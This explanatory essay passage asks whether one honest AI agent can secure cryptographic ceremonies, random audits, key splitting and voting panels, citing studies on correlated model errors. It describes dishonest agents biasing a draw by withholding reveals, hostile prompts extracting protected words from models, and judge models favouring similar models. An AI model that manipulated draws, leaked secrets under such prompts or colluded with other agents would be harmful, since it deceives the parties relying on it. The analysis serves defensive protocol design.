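A ceremony like Ethereum's meets the first three conditions whether Bob is a person or an agent, because the mathematics is the same. If agents contribute, whether one honest participant is enough depends almost entirely on the fourth. Any other task has to meet all four.

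### A random audit

Suppose ten companies share a payment system, and each has an agent. Every month the agents choose 100 of the 1,000 payments for an audit. The companies first publish hashes of their records, so that nobody can alter a payment after the draw. Each agent then draws a number from 0 to 999 and publishes a commitment to it. When all ten commitments are public, the agents reveal their numbers and add them up modulo 1,000, and a hash of the total picks the payments. (Real numbers would be much longer.)

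If nine dishonest agents' numbers add up to 640 and the honest agent's number is 385, the total is 1,025, which reduces to 25 modulo 1,000. The dishonest agents committed to their numbers before they could see the honest agent's. The honest agent was equally likely to draw any number, so all 1,000 results were equally likely. Anyone can check the commitments and repeat the addition.

This task is easier than a ceremony in one respect. The honest agent has to hide its number only until the others have committed, perhaps for a few seconds, and then publishes it, so it has no secret to delete.

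An agent can bias the draw by quitting, as Cleve showed for coin tosses. The last agent to reveal its number can calculate the total before the others. Suppose its company wants to hide a payment that has a 10% chance of being selected for audit. If the others carry on without a missing number, the agent can withhold its own whenever the total would select the payment, and so get a second draw. The payment is then audited only if both draws select it, which happens 1% of the time. A company that secretly controls three of the ten agents could choose among eight totals, and would be caught about once in 100 million draws.

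The group can penalize participants who quit. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), a protocol for drawing random numbers on a blockchain, requires a deposit from each participant. It also calculates the order of reveals from everyone's commitments, so nobody can simply choose to go last. In an audit, the companies could agree to examine every payment of a company whose agent fails to reveal.

They should put such rules into software beforehand. *Trilemma* (2026) simulates agents acting for people with conflicting interests. A message mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents flipped a coin in only two, and more often one of them refused. In one run, the coin rule depended on the first message after a deadline, and the agents argued about which message that was.

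### Random numbers from a language model

An honest agent that makes up its number may still fail the first requirement of a ceremony, an unpredictable draw. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that models asked for random numbers often give nearly the same answers every time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a preference for 42, probably because the number is common in training data, and an attacker who knew of this preference would try 42 first.

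Agents in a group can also be predictable together, a problem addressed in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026). According to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison* (2026), someone with enough access to the system or knowledge of the prompt can predict the seeds a model generates.

The solution is for the agent to run a program that takes its randomness from the operating system, but someone still has to read that program. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* warns that code for drawing random numbers commonly sets a fixed seed, which makes the output the same on every run. That is useful in an experiment, but in a ceremony it would make the agent's secret predictable.

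### Splitting a key

Suppose the ten agents instead hold shares of a key that signs large payments, and the key works only if all ten take part. One honest agent can block a payment by refusing to take part. But it has to guard its share for as long as the key is in use and judge every request correctly. If its operator shuts it down and loses the share, nobody can sign with that key again.

Requiring fewer shares would allow for such losses, but one honest agent would no longer be enough. Splitting a key therefore meets the second condition but not the first or third, unless nobody will ever need to use the key, as with tau.

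### A panel that judges reports

Now suppose the ten agents vote on whether a report is true. An honest agent's random number protects the total whatever the others add, but the other nine agents can outvote an honest agent. One competent and honest member is therefore much less valuable here.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

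In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × (average correlation of their errors). With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent ones.

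Weighting votes by estimated reliability can help a little. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of nine small models from their pattern of agreement, without using the right answers. The weighted vote scored 76.9% on 1,560 questions, 2.0 points more than the best single model. But the method assumes that the models err independently once the true answer is fixed, so agents under one owner that always agreed with each other might look like the most reliable members of the panel.

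The panel could also require unanimity, so that one honest agent can block a false report. However, the panel would then reject any true report that even one agent mistakenly rejects. If each of ten agents independently rejects 5% of true reports, the panel rejects about 40% of them.

One honest agent is enough if it can produce evidence that the others can check. If a report claims that a list contains no duplicates, one agent can disprove it by pointing to two identical entries, however many agents voted the other way. Fraud proofs in rollups work like this. Most reports contain at least some claims that nobody can settle this way.

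One honest agent is also not enough when agents must agree on a value. In the game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents have to settle on one number while malicious members try to prevent it. The game ends only when 66% vote to stop, so a lone honest agent can't force that outcome.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same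 architecture agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models.

Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so a fair comparison must correct for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, they are halfway between 82% and 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

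They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

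Using different model families usually helps, but not by much. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mix of questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The studies measured errors differently, so results are comparable only within each row.

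| | Correlation within a family or provider | Correlation across them |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tests 15 models on rough numerical estimates, also finds no clear difference between families. Even a lower correlation may not prevent many shared mistakes. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, two models from one family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Part of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, and using different families doesn't remove that part.

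### When every model fails

A ceremony fails only if every contributor fails, and the correlations between pairs of contributors aren't enough to determine how often that happens. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. Two different cases fit these rates. In the first, either all three fail or exactly one does, with the four possible outcomes equally likely, so all three fail together 25% of the time. In the second, either none fails or exactly two do, again with four equally likely outcomes, so the three never all fail together.

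Chen therefore directly counted the problems that every model missed. All 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be due to mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no multiple-choice question that every model missed, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all missed the same 10 of 79. With four options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess right. Handling a secret safely is more like an open-ended question, because there are many ways to get it wrong.

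### Ten agents

Suppose ten agents contribute to a ceremony, and each model family has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of failing as a whole, perhaps because all its agents write the same bug into their software.

| Families among the ten agents | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10^13 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

The number of agents makes no difference in the last two rows. A thousand agents from three families would still all fail once in 8,000 ceremonies.

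Even the figure of 1 in 8,000 holds only if the three families fail independently. If two families each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p^2 + ρ × p × (1 − p). For p = 5% and the correlation of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues measured across providers, this is about 2.2%, or 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 400 for independent families. The chance that three such families all fail could be anything from zero to 1 in 45. If one shared cause produced all of the correlation, as in the common-mode formula, the chance would be about 1 in 46, and adding more families would hardly reduce it.

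This calculation is only an illustration, because it is based on wrong test answers rather than leaked secrets. A ceremony client might work correctly for every model family, or a flaw in a shared library might make them all fail at once. Nobody seems to have measured how often different models mishandle a secret in the same way. The closest evidence is the repeat of the missile-launch experiment with coding agents, where different agents' programs often contained the same geometry mistake.

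Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. At that level, two families would both fail about once in 170 ceremonies instead of once in 45. Adding the smaller models to a voting panel can make it less accurate. In their test, a mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. But a weak contributor can't spoil a ceremony as long as somebody checks its contribution, so an organiser could add older models, small models and a few people who use dice to generate randomness. The only drawback would be the extra time.

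### The operator's copy

Bob knows whether he wrote his 7 on a slip of paper, but an agent can't know whether its operator kept a copy of its secret. The company or person who runs the agent can log everything it reads and writes, copy its memory while it works, or save the whole machine and restore it later. A restored agent would have the same memories as the original, including the memory of having erased the secret. No participant can prove to others that it deleted its secret, and an agent may not even be able to confirm this for itself.

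An agent that contributes on its own behalf still relies on whoever runs it. If one company hosts all ten agents in the audit example, it can read nine agents' numbers before the tenth agent commits, then choose the tenth number to produce any total it wants.

The agent can reduce the risk by starting a small program that draws the secret, updates the string and erases the secret without displaying it, so that it stays out of the model's conversation log. This protects against careless logging, but not against an operator who can read the program's memory.

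Enclaves, the protected areas of a processor described earlier, are meant to stop even that. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in such hardware, with signed reports of which model had run on which data. Hashing each model took about a minute and was done only once. After that, the hardware reports added less than 0.2% to the running time. So an outsider could check, with little extra computation, that an agent is running the expected model and program. A contributor to a ceremony could put just the small program in the enclave.

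Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He also exclude side channels, such as timing or power consumption, from their security model. If all ten agents used chips from one manufacturer, a stolen signing key could discredit all ten reports.

### A thousand agents with one owner

Starting another copy of an agent takes one command, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the number of agents in a ceremony. The copies can't undo an honest contribution, just as a person using several names can't. But a sceptic should count the separate operators and check whether they depend on the same model or cloud provider.

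*MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed governance system for groups of agents, includes a security proof for sessions between two agents that holds even if one of them is corrupt. Cryptographic identity systems like this can show which registered agent sent a message, but not whether two registered agents have different owners. An enclave's report can't show that either, since one company can buy a thousand genuine chips.

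Model names can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An organiser who counted them as two families would probably have been wrong.

Evidence of separate control has to come from outside the agents. The earlier advice on choosing human participants applies to the agents' operators, who should also publish which model each agent used.

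### What agents would be good at

The operator problem disappears when the person who wants reassurance runs the agent. A sceptic can run an agent on their own computer to contribute for them. The agent can wait for days in a lobby like Ethereum's, contribute, and then confirm that the transcript includes its contribution.

Agents can also do the checking that people skip. Every wallet or company that relies on Ethereum's string could have an agent check the transcript and repeat the check whenever someone publishes a new verifier. An agent could have noticed the repeated element in Veil Cash's verification key.

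An agent could easily write a separate client from the specification for each contributor. Shared mistakes would remain, so it would be sensible to use several models to write the clients and others to review the code. The discovery of the Orchard flaw showed that such reviews can work.

### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that parties give their private data to one model they all trust. This is almost the opposite of a ceremony, which is designed so that nobody has to trust any particular participant.

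Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (32-bit whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). The model must be capable and trustworthy and keep nothing after it answers, and the system must control where information can flow. Cryptography can already solve this problem. The proposal is meant for questions that are hard to write as a circuit, such as whether two research groups are working on the same idea. A regulator could also ask whether a company stores customers' data safely, and learn only yes or no.

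The parties have to limit the number of comparisons as well as restrict the output. If one millionaire could repeat the comparison with a different number each time, 32 well-chosen numbers would reveal the other's exact wealth.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic proofs. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when checking whether neighbouring points in 1,000 random graphs had different colours. Even that model did better when it wrote a program to do the checking, and today's models are far more capable, but capability doesn't show that a model will keep a secret.

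Duddu and He built a working version. In tests with questions about a private document, hostile prompts made two of their three models reveal protected words every time, and the third 57% of the time. After they trained the models to resist and added a second model to check the answers, the rate fell to about 1%. A checked answer took 10 to 12 seconds, or about 40 if the system had to rewrite it. Cryptographic methods can take minutes for each word or part of a word.

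The test for paraphrased secrets is less convincing. Qwen3-8B checked the answers for leaks before release, and another copy of Qwen3-8B then judged whether any leaks remained. The second copy could easily miss the same paraphrases as the first. The 1% figure doesn't have this problem, because it comes from searching for the exact words.

Adding more intermediaries would not help, since each would see the private data. If three models each had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 14%. If three contributors to a ceremony each had the same independent 5% chance of leaking their secret, all three would leak in only one of every 8,000 ceremonies on average.
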